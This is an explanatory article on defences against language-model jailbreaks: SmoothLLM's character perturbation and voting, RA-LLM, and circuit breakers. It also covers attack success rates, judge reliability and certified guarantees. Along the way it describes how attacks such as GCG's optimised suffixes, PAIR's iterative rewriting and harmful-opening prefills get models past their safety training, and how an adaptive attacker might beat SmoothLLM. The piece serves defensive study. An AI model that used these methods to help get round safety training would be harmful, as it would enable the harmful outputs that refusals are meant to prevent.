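# Jailbreak defences that smooth over perturbed prompts, recheck refusals or reroute representations

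## Jailbreaks and the three kinds of defence

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse requests for things such as malware or advice on a burglary. Users and researchers have found ways around that training since the first of these systems came out.

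Three defences from 2023 and 2024 intervene at different points. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers. RA-LLM (for "robustly aligned"), also from 2023, deletes random pieces of the prompt and checks whether the model now refuses. Circuit breakers, from 2024, leave the prompt unchanged and retrain the model so that the internal states behind harmful answers no longer lead to them.

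### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it like this, for a prompt of n tokens and an answer of H tokens:

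$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it, including the words the model has just produced, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest.

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages, after the model has learned to predict text. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights (the model's internal numbers) to make good sample answers more probable, and they include some harmful prompts paired with refusals. Only a small share of these pairs is needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often gave safe answers to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts when such pairs made up about 5 per cent of the training examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning or a related method, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more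 probable.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that, with GPT-5, OpenAI replaced a yes-or-no decision on each request with a reward that penalises unsafe content by its severity and credits safe partial help. This matters for any defence that checks for a refusal, because a careful partial answer may not contain one.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because the model has also learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, so a prompt can set these objectives against the safety training and make refusal the less likely continuation. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because the model learned from far more varied text than the safety examples cover, so it understands requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. Attacks based on these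 two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful prompts tried on the GPT-4 and Claude of the day, although any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation, using combinations of techniques that a model can withstand individually.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a more mechanical account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which examines where in an answer safety training takes effect. On 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases of apology or inability 96.1 per cent of the time. The version of the model without safety training answered 68.6 per cent of the instructions harmfully, but when the researchers began its answers with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between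 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. A model can apparently look safe by doing little more than opening its answers with an apology.

When Qi and colleagues began safety-trained models' answers with the first tokens of a harmful reply, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Their explanation is that people who write training examples do not write answers that start to help and then refuse, and that in reinforcement learning the model so rarely produces a harmful start that it is hardly ever penalised for what follows.

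Later training methods have extended the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged order of training that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and the 100th token. But Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared three training methods on three models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) and found that none met all their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can still correct.

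### Optimised strings and fluent persuasion

A token-level attack adds a machine-optimised, usually meaningless string to a request. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG leaves the harmful request as it stands and searches for a string that makes an agreeing first phrase as probable as possible. It aims at the very place where Qi and colleagues found most of the safety training. The search relies on gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if a given token changed, and computing them takes white-box access: the attacker needs the model's weights and internal states. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and look at what comes back. (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, split black-box access further, by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities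 or only its text.)

Using a separate string for each request, GCG got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests from Vicuna-7B, an open model, and to 56 of 100 from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The strings also worked on models whose weights the attackers had never seen. By trying several strings per request, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers to 86.6 per cent of requests from GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent from GPT-4, but only 2.1 per cent from Claude 2.

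A semantic attack uses fluent language and works through what the prompt means or how it frames the request. Early ones were written by hand, often as elaborate role-play in which the user gives the model a character to perform. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which automates the writing of these prompts. One language model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model revises its prompt based on the score. PAIR needs only black-box access and few queries. Its successes on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, whereas GCG uses roughly 256,000 per request. PAIR succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Vicuna-13B, 48 per cent to GPT-4, 4 per cent to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.

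Those rates are for models from 2023. Jailbreaking the best-guarded systems now takes much more work, but it is still possible. Speaking for the UK AI Security Institute in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that every frontier model the institute had tested could still be jailbroken, but that the time required had risen for some models from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many requests) below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. These results cover only one organisation's attacks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal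 jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

All these percentages are attack success rates: the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Something has to decide which answers count, and that something is the judge, which may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model. If the judge gives an answer R the value 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, the rate over n requests is

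$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JB}(R_j)$$

The difficult part is JB, which decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak. Early studies used a keyword rule that counted an answer as a jailbreak unless it began with a listed refusal phrase (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*).

The same attack on the same model can have different measured success rates depending on how the answers are judged. In an invented example, an attack sends a model twenty harmful requests. Eight answers are plain refusals, six ramble or restate the question without giving anything useful, four help straight away, and two apologise and then help. The keyword rule counts the six useless answers and the four that help straight away, which gives a rate of 50 per cent. A careful human reader counts the four and the two that apologise first, which gives 30 per cent. A stricter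 judge that requires complete instructions might find them in only three answers, which gives 15 per cent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a published case in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the order of the two models. Such reversals may not be typical. Across 79 models, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found a keyword judge more permissive than a model judge, but the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.87). The level of a success rate deserves the least trust. GCG, for instance, had a reported success rate of 56 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but Chao and colleagues measured 2 per cent on the same model with a different list of requests and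 a different judge.

They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as their judge and measured its errors against the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the failed jailbreaks and missed 47 per cent of the successful ones, while the keyword rule wrongly flagged 23 per cent and missed 16 per cent. They preferred Llama Guard because it raised fewer false alarms, which is defensible, but their jailbreak success rates are probably too low as a result.

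Newer judges do better, at least on the usual test sets. Mu compared six on two sets of human-labelled answers, and the best agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of one set and 95.2 per cent of the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance on 6,642 human-labelled answers. Part of the gap arises because this sample holds only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals. However, an attack's success rate depends on those flagged answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which resubmits a request many times with small random changes, had the lowest rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

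Two collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, contains 500 harmful strings for an attacker to extract word for word and 500 harmful instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 with an image, in seven categories including cybercrime and copyright violation. Its standard classifier counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack even if the result is wrong, such as malware that would not run, to separate a model's safety from its competence. HarmBench also fixes the length of the answers, because Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change a keyword-based success rate by up to 30 per cent.

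### Two requests, three defences

Suppose one user asks how to prune a rose bush, and another asks for help with a burglary and attaches a GCG string that jailbreaks the undefended model.

SmoothLLM makes, say, ten copies of each prompt and randomly changes a fraction of the characters in each. The optimised string in the burglary prompt stops working once a few of its characters change, so the model refuses most of the copies and, by majority vote, the user gets one of the refusals. The changes to the rose prompt only add typing errors, so the model answers the copies and a judge inside the defence flags none of the answers. The user receives an answer to one of the misspelt versions, which may be slightly worse than the answer to the original. The defence works outside the model, so whoever runs it only needs to be able to send the model queries.

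RA-LLM first gives the model the original prompt. If the model refuses, the refusal stands. If it answers, as it does here in both cases, RA-LLM withholds the answer and queries the model again with copies of the prompt from which random tokens have been deleted. The model refuses copies of the burglary request that no longer contain the full string, and if it refuses enough of them, RA-LLM rejects the request. The question about pruning roses is harmless even with words missing, so the model answers the copies and the user receives the original answer. RA-LLM also needs only query access to the model. It uses the altered copies only as a check, whereas SmoothLLM takes its answer from them.

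Circuit breakers are trained into the model before either user sends a prompt. The developer, who needs access to the weights, fine-tunes the model's representations, which are the vectors of activations that each layer computes for a token. This training moves the representations of harmful answers away from their original directions. Both prompts then go in unaltered, and the model runs once on each. It may well start to comply with the burglary request, but as the harmful content forms, the computation is disrupted and the text breaks down into near gibberish. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that this may make the output even harder to judge. The rose answer should stay the same, because the training also holds the representations of harmless text in place.

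### What to ask of a defence

Robey and colleagues set four requirements for a defence against jailbreaks. Attack mitigation means that the defence should reduce the success of attacks, both in experiments and provably, and withstand attackers who adapt to it. Non-conservatism means that it should not achieve safety by stopping the model from answering, which would make the model useless. Efficiency means that it should need no retraining and few extra queries. Compatibility means that it should work with any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

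The list favours wrappers, and the people who wrote it had built one. If the list is taken literally, circuit breakers fail on efficiency because they need retraining, and an outsider cannot apply them to a closed model. But a company that trains its own model may well spend less on a single round of fine-tuning than on ten queries for every prompt over the life of the product. The first two requirements do not favour wrappers, but in all three defences, meeting one makes it harder to meet the other.

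A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence under test, and is typically a file of prompts that once worked on another model. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues don't count running a stock algorithm such as GCG with modest computing power as adaptive, because they require the attacker to change the method to suit the defence. They borrow this standard from computer security, which assumes that the adversary knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

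Image-recognition researchers learned this lesson about a decade earlier. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and they published one defence after another, many of which failed against slight variants of known attacks. These failures came to light quickly because testing took little computation. A picture is a grid of numbers that can be changed by any amount, so a simple gradient method finds a damaging change fast, and more reliably than a person could. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes automatic search slow and computationally demanding, and skilled people still often beat it. According to Nasr and colleagues, many language-model researchers fell back on testing with fixed lists of old jailbreaks, against which almost any new defence looks good. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, including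 circuit breakers, they broke through most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

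## How SmoothLLM alters characters and takes a vote

SmoothLLM is based on the observation that most strings produced by GCG stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey and colleagues took GCG strings for the requests in AdvBench, aimed at two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and randomly altered between 5 and 20 per cent of the characters in each string. The unaltered strings succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 51 per cent of those to Llama 2. At nearly every level of alteration, the success rate at least halved, and at 10 per cent it fell below 1 per cent for some kinds of change (the preprint's text and figure caption differ on which).

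The likely reason is that GCG picks its string token by token, for its exact effect on a model. One wrong character can change how the surrounding text splits into tokens, replacing a carefully chosen token with several unplanned ones. The request survives much better because text with a few typos is still readable. A moderate amount of random damage should therefore disable the string and leave the request legible.

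### Copies, answers and a vote

SmoothLLM makes no attempt to find the string, or even to decide whether there is one. It damages the user's whole prompt, at a rate q, which is the percentage of characters affected. Robey and colleagues tried three ways of doing the damage. Take the question "How do I prune a rose bush?", which has 27 characters. With q at 10 per cent, and rounding down, each method affects two of them:

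- Insertion adds a random character after each chosen one: "How doR I prune a rose bu;sh?"
- Swapping replaces each chosen character with a random one: "How do I pr#ne a roKe bush?"
- Patching replaces an unbroken run of characters: "How do I prune a r%Xe bush?"

SmoothLLM draws the new characters from a set of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and white-space characters. In the attacks on Llama 2, prompts averaged 168 characters, about 95 of them in the GCG string. Swapping 10 per cent of the characters in a prompt of that length therefore replaces 16, of which about nine on average fall in the string.

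One damaged copy might by chance leave the string in working order, so SmoothLLM makes N copies, each with its own random damage. The model answers all of them, and a judge marks each answer 1 for a jailbreak or 0 otherwise. The vote V is then

$$V=\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big)>\gamma\right]$$

where Q_j is the j-th copy and LLM(Q_j) is the model's answer to it. V equals 1 if the share of flagged answers is greater than the margin γ, and 0 if it is not. The margin is one half unless the operator changes it. SmoothLLM returns one of the answers whose mark agrees with V, and the code that Robey and colleagues released picks it at random.

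Say N is 10 and the prompt is the burglary request with its GCG string. If the judge flags three of the ten answers, the average is 0.3, V is 0, and the user gets one of the seven unflagged answers, presumably a refusal. If it flags five, the tie counts as safe because the average must be greater than 0.5 for V to be 1. If it flags seven, V is 1, and the user gets one of the seven harmful answers.

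That last outcome looks perverse, since the judge has just flagged the answer that SmoothLLM returns. It happens because the method has no refusal of its own to give. This is partly because SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, an image-recognition technique that adds noise to many copies of a picture and reports the label the classifier gives most often. An image classifier has to report some label, so returning the majority's choice makes sense there.

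The code also shows a practical reason not to refuse whenever V is 1. Its judge is a keyword rule that looks for 13 phrases of apology or inability anywhere in an answer and flags every answer that contains none of them. Good answers to a question about pruning roses contain none of these phrases, so the rule flags all ten, V is 1, and the user rightly receives one of them. If the code refused whenever V was 1, it would refuse nearly every harmless question. With this judge, the vote is in effect a count of refusals. An operator whose judge could recognise harm could block the answer when a majority is flagged, but that would be an addition to the method as Robey and colleagues define it.

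Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. If each copy independently has a 20 per cent chance of jailbreaking the model, the chance that six or more out of ten will do so is about 0.6 per cent. If each copy has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of a harmful majority is about 85 per cent, and a single altered copy with no vote would be safer. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how often random character changes make the attack fail. Robey and colleagues' formula for choosing N and q assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed. According to Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, this rarely holds in practice.

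### Results on the models of 2023

The main experiments ran GCG strings for AdvBench requests through SmoothLLM five times, with 2 to 10 copies of each prompt (N) and 5 to 20 per cent of the characters altered (q). Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2. Altering 5 per cent of the characters was enough to halve both rates, and swaps with more than six copies reduced them to below 1 per cent.

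Even two copies lowered GCG's success rate considerably. Both copies must jailbreak the model for the attack to succeed, since a tie counts as safe. With q at 10 per cent, swaps cut the success rate to 13.9 per cent on Vicuna and 3.1 per cent on Llama 2, and insertions cut it to 19.1 and 2.8 per cent. Patches were less effective, leaving it at 39.8 and 11.0 per cent. A patch can miss the adversarial string entirely, and at the average lengths in the Vicuna data, about a third would fall wholly within the request.

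These numbers are hard to reconcile with the observation that started the project. If altering 10 per cent of a string left it working less than 1 per cent of the time, two altered copies should hardly ever both succeed, but on Vicuna they did in 13.9 per cent of cases at best. The vote may already have lowered the rates in the first experiment, which Robey and colleagues describe in the appendix as runs of SmoothLLM with 2 to 10 copies. Another possible explanation is that the full defence also garbles the request, which confuses the keyword judge. Either way, a single altered string is probably less fragile than the opening figure suggests.

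To attack models that outsiders could reach only through a company's interface, the researchers reused strings optimised on Vicuna and Llama 2. Without a defence, the Vicuna strings succeeded on 28.7 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 24.9 per cent to Google's PaLM 2, 5.6 per cent to GPT-4 and less than 2 per cent to the two Claude models. SmoothLLM reduced all of these rates to below 1 per cent. But the researchers tried five values of q and six of N and plotted the best result for each model, whereas an operator has to fix both values before an attack arrives.

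A comparison at one setting (N = 10, q = 5 per cent) is more informative. It uses JailbreakBench, a benchmark with 100 harmful requests, stored attack prompts and a common judge. Robey, who helped create the benchmark, describes it at length in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The table gives attack success rates in per cent. It includes a perplexity filter, a much simpler defence that rejects a prompt if a language model assigns its wording too low a probability.

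| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The perplexity filter does as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, and it needs no extra answers from the model. Even deleting every word not in a dictionary cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58 to 10 per cent. Against this attack, SmoothLLM's ten damaged copies therefore use extra computation for protection that simpler measures already provide. However, JailbreakBench's leaderboard, as Robey shows it, lists a random-search attack that succeeded on 73 per cent of requests to a Llama 2 model behind a perplexity filter.

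SmoothLLM beats the filter against PAIR, but PAIR is also the attack against which it looks weakest in absolute terms. PAIR's prompts are fluent, so they can still work with typing errors, and the attack keeps about half its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The choice of setting can matter a lot. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cuts PAIR's success by a factor of about six in the table, but Robey and colleagues report a factor of 29 elsewhere in the preprint, in a chart that shows the best setting from a sweep.

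Differences of two or three points in these tests mean little because each rate comes from about 100 prompts. With the same attack, model and settings (GCG, GPT-4, ten copies, 5 per cent of characters altered), the attack success rate is 0 per cent in one of the preprint's tables and 3 per cent in another, compared with 1 per cent without a defence. AdvBench is larger, but some of its 520 requests overlap in topic, and Robey and colleagues counted 24 about bomb-making.

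In the preprint, Robey and colleagues also report near-zero success rates for random search and for AmpleGCG, a model trained to generate GCG-like strings, and claim the state of the art on all four attacks. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they claim only "improved robustness".

### Why more damage can look like more jailbreaks

With four copies or fewer, some of the measured attack success rates were higher at a q of 20 per cent than at lower values, although one would expect altering more characters to weaken the attack. Robey and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often could not make sense of the prompt and replied that it was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Such a reply is harmless, but it contains none of the 13 phrases, so the keyword rule counts it as a jailbreak. They call the value of q at which this starts the incoherency threshold, and advise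 operators to keep q below it.

The mistake affects both the vote and the final score, because the released code uses the same rule to mark the copies and to score the final answer. The final answer always agrees with the vote, so the measured success rate is the share of prompts for which V came out as 1. If baffled replies outnumber refusals among the copies, the code returns a baffled reply and records a successful attack. Such an accidental majority is less likely with more copies, which fits the effect appearing mainly at small N.

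Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. The list of phrases includes "As an" and "Hello!", and the rule accepts them anywhere in the text, so a harmful answer that opens with a greeting counts as safe. The main GCG results don't show how often that happened. JailbreakBench later compared judges on 300 answers, a third of them to harmless questions, and Robey reports that the keyword rule agreed with the majority of three experts on only 56 per cent. It wrongly flagged 64.2 per cent of the answers that the experts considered acceptable, partly because the rule flags any helpful answer to a harmless question. The JailbreakBench results in the table above were not scored with this rule, which is a good reason to prefer them to the AdvBench results.

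### What the defence costs

SmoothLLM multiplies the model's work by N, the number of altered copies. On one A100 graphics processor, Robey and colleagues measured 3.66 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with two swapped copies and 4.21 seconds with ten. The waiting time grows slowly because the processor can handle the copies side by side, but ten copies still take ten times the computation of a single prompt, which would matter for a busy service. The user also sees nothing until the model has finished all the answers and the judge has marked them.

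The preprint compares this with the time the attack takes. GCG needs about 90 minutes on the same processor to produce a string, so defending is over a thousand times faster than attacking. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker may reuse a string after computing it once, whereas the operator must run the defence on every prompt from every user, and nearly all of those prompts are harmless.

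SmoothLLM also makes answers to harmless prompts less accurate, because the model is answering misspelt versions of them. The preprint's main example is PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning in which the model chooses between two options. With patches, q at 5 per cent and 20 copies, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent and Llama 2's from 76.7 to 70.3. Swaps, which brought GCG's success rate below 1 per cent, lowered accuracy further at the same setting, to 66.1 per cent for Vicuna and 64.3 for Llama 2. Guessing would score about 50, so with swaps Vicuna lost roughly two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

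With only two copies the losses were even greater, and Vicuna scored 58.8 per cent with swaps. The tie rule is a plausible cause. If one of the two misspelt questions triggers an apology, the vote is tied and the user gets the apology.

OpenBookQA, one of two further tests, is a set of elementary science questions with four options each. With swaps, Vicuna's score fell from 33.1 to 23.2 per cent and Llama 2's from 33.8 to 24.8, which is no better than guessing. The undefended models were not far above that level. Robey and colleagues describe performance on both tests as particularly close to that of the undefended models, which is hard to accept for OpenBookQA.

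All these accuracy figures are for a q of 2 or 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one altered character. The preprint shows performance on an instruction-following benchmark declining linearly as q grows. Its suggestions for future work include using a model to repair the damaged copies and paraphrasing the prompt instead of misspelling it.

### A variant that answers the original prompt

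An obvious remedy is to use the copies only for the vote and then answer the user's original prompt. Robey and colleagues propose something like this, with the margin γ raised to (N−1)/N. For ten copies that is 0.9, so V equals 1 only if the judge flags all ten answers, which tilts the vote strongly towards "safe". According to the preprint, when V is 0, the defence returns the model's answer to the unperturbed prompt.

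Taken literally, that rule cannot stop a successful jailbreak. Suppose a GCG prompt jailbreaks the model and SmoothLLM makes its ten copies. If the model refuses even one copy, V is 0, and the defence returns the answer to the original prompt, which is the jailbreak. If the model refuses none, V is 1, and the defence returns one of the flagged answers, which is also a jailbreak.

In the reported results on the JailbreakBench requests, the tilted variant cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 58 per cent to 0, and PAIR's from 82 to 43. On the instruction-following benchmark, it matched the undefended model at every value of q. Under the printed rule, GCG's rate would have stayed near 58 per cent, so Robey and colleagues must have run a different rule.

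The most likely explanation is that the text reverses the condition by mistake. Suppose the defence used the keyword rule as its judge, and returned the answer to the original prompt when V was 1 and one of the refusals when V was 0. A GCG prompt would draw at least one refusal from ten damaged copies, and the user would receive that refusal. A harmless question would draw none, so V would be 1 and the user would receive a normal answer to the original, undamaged question. This version accounts for both sets of results, and would make the variant very similar to RA-LLM.

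The reversed rule remains a reconstruction. The released code fixes the margin at one half and does not contain the variant, and Robey's dissertation repeats the printed rule unchanged. Anyone who implements the variant as printed will build a defence that does nothing. Anyone who implements the reversed rule should check for over-refusal, because one refusal in ten would be enough to reject a harmless question that sounds alarming. A benchmark of innocuous instructions would not reveal this problem. JailbreakBench would be a better test because it includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones.

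### A test by other researchers

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B at its default setting of ten copies, with 10 per cent of characters swapped. They took their attack prompts from JailbreakBench's collection and used Llama-3-70B as the judge, which had agreed with experts on 90.7 per cent of answers in JailbreakBench's comparison. GCG's success rate fell from 94 to 7 per cent. The final rate is higher than in the SmoothLLM preprint, but the result confirms the preprint's main claim that altering characters works against ready-made GCG strings.

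SmoothLLM did less well in the other tests. PAIR's success rate fell only from 84.1 to 65.8 per cent, a smaller drop than the preprint reported. The random-search attack still succeeded on about two thirds of its prompts, against 96 per cent without a defence, although Robey and colleagues had reported a rate near zero. This attack combines an optimised string with a hand-written template in ordinary language, and the template may well survive character changes that make the string ineffective. If so, a single prompt can contain both a token-level and a semantic attack, and SmoothLLM counters only the token-level part.

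Hase and colleagues also measured how the default setting, a q of 10 per cent, affects ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a system's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, Vicuna's win rate fell from 61.5 to 27.8 per cent. On the instruction-following benchmark used in the preprint, accuracy fell from 47 to 24 per cent. The defence therefore roughly halved both scores, though the preprint's description of the trade-off as modest may be fair at a q of 2 per cent. Hase and colleagues were presenting a competing defence, which they tested at several strengths, but they tested SmoothLLM at only one. A lower q would probably have lowered the scores less.

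### The adaptive test

Every result so far comes from static attacks. Robey and colleagues also tried to attack their own defence. They first show that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM doesn't provide them. SmoothLLM picks its changes at random and then takes a yes-or-no vote, so a small change to the prompt produces no smooth change in the output that an optimiser could follow.

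The researchers next tried to optimise a string for its average effect over many damaged copies. This failed because changing characters changes the number of tokens, so the gradients for different copies have different sizes and cannot be added. They therefore built a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM that keeps the length fixed by altering random tokens in the string instead of random characters in the prompt. GCG strings optimised against the stand-in did no better than ordinary GCG strings when used on the real defence with ten copies.

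This is more than most defence papers of the time attempted, and it counts as adaptive even by the strict standard of Nasr and colleagues. It is evidence that SmoothLLM withstands the first sensible modification of GCG. But the attack could have failed for either of two reasons, and the result does not show which. The optimiser may never have found strings that withstand random token changes, in which case a stronger optimiser might find them. Or it may have found such strings, but they did not also withstand random character changes, in which case the stand-in was a poor substitute for SmoothLLM. The reported success rates are for SmoothLLM alone, not the stand-in, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

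The proof that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly is also limited, because it applies only to attackers who need gradients. PAIR needs only the text of the model's answers, so it could attack the defended system directly, revising its prompts until they survive the character changes and the vote. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR prompts that had not been revised in this way, and 47 per cent of them still got through on Vicuna.

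## What the mathematical guarantees for smoothing promise

Experiments can only show that a defence stops the attacks somebody has tried. A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Image-recognition researchers obtained such a proof with randomised smoothing, the technique that SmoothLLM adapts to text. Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM too, but unlike the image guarantee, it depends on an assumption about the attack.

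### A certified radius for pictures

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any image classifier f, however fragile. They add random noise to every number in a picture x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and look at the class f gives to the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give:

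$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose an attacker changes the picture by δ. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's numbers. If the noise is much larger than δ, noisy copies of the altered picture look much like noisy copies of the original, so f's votes on the two sets can't differ much.

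Cohen and colleagues work out how much they can differ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of the original picture the winning class. In the worst case, the boundary of that class is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, because then the change pushes as many copies as possible across it. With two classes, the winner's probability falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

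where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The winner keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which is true for every change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

R is the certified radius. With σ at 0.5, a winner with 90 per cent of the votes has a radius of 0.64, and a winner with 99 per cent has a radius of 1.16. A bare majority gives a radius of zero. On this scale, a change of size 1 can alter one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

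The theorem holds regardless of how f works or how the attacker found δ, but the radii are small and the noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier that was right on 67 per cent of unaltered test pictures. They could certify 49 per cent of the test pictures as correctly classified under any change smaller than 0.5. At a radius of 3 they could certify only 12 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44 per cent.

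Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to be 99.9 per cent sure of each radius, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. The ten copies in a typical SmoothLLM run would be too few to guarantee much of a radius. Even if all ten agreed, one could conclude with the same confidence only that p_A is at least about 0.501, which gives a radius of about 0.003σ.

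### SmoothLLM's certificate assumes a fragile attack

An image certificate uses f's votes to show that no change smaller than R can overturn the majority. For the SmoothLLM certificate, Robey and colleagues instead start by assuming that the attack fails when enough of its characters change, and calculate from this how the votes will split.

In the analysis, a prompt has m characters and consists of a request followed by an adversarial string of m_S characters. The string is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the string's characters have changed, and succeeds whenever fewer have. For example, a jailbreak with a 6-unstable string still works if up to five of the string's characters change, but fails if six or more do.

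Now take one copy. With swaps, SmoothLLM picks M positions at random from the whole prompt, where M is q per cent of m, rounded down. Some of these positions fall in the request and some in the string. Let X be the number that fall in the string. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the chance of drawing i aces in a hand of cards:

$$\Pr[X=i]=\frac{C(m_S,\,i)\;C(m-m_S,\,M-i)}{C(m,\,M)}$$

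C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor counts the ways to choose i positions inside the string, and the second counts the ways to choose the rest outside it. The denominator counts all the ways to choose M positions. The copy is harmless if X is at least k, so the chance α that a single copy does not jailbreak the model is the sum of these probabilities from i = k upwards. Robey and colleagues add a small correction, because a random replacement has a 1 in 100 chance of matching the original character.

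The vote comes next. SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe, so it succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless. Each copy is independently harmless with probability α, which gives a binomial sum for the defence success probability (DSP), the chance that SmoothLLM does not return a jailbreak:

$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}C(N,\,t)\;\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

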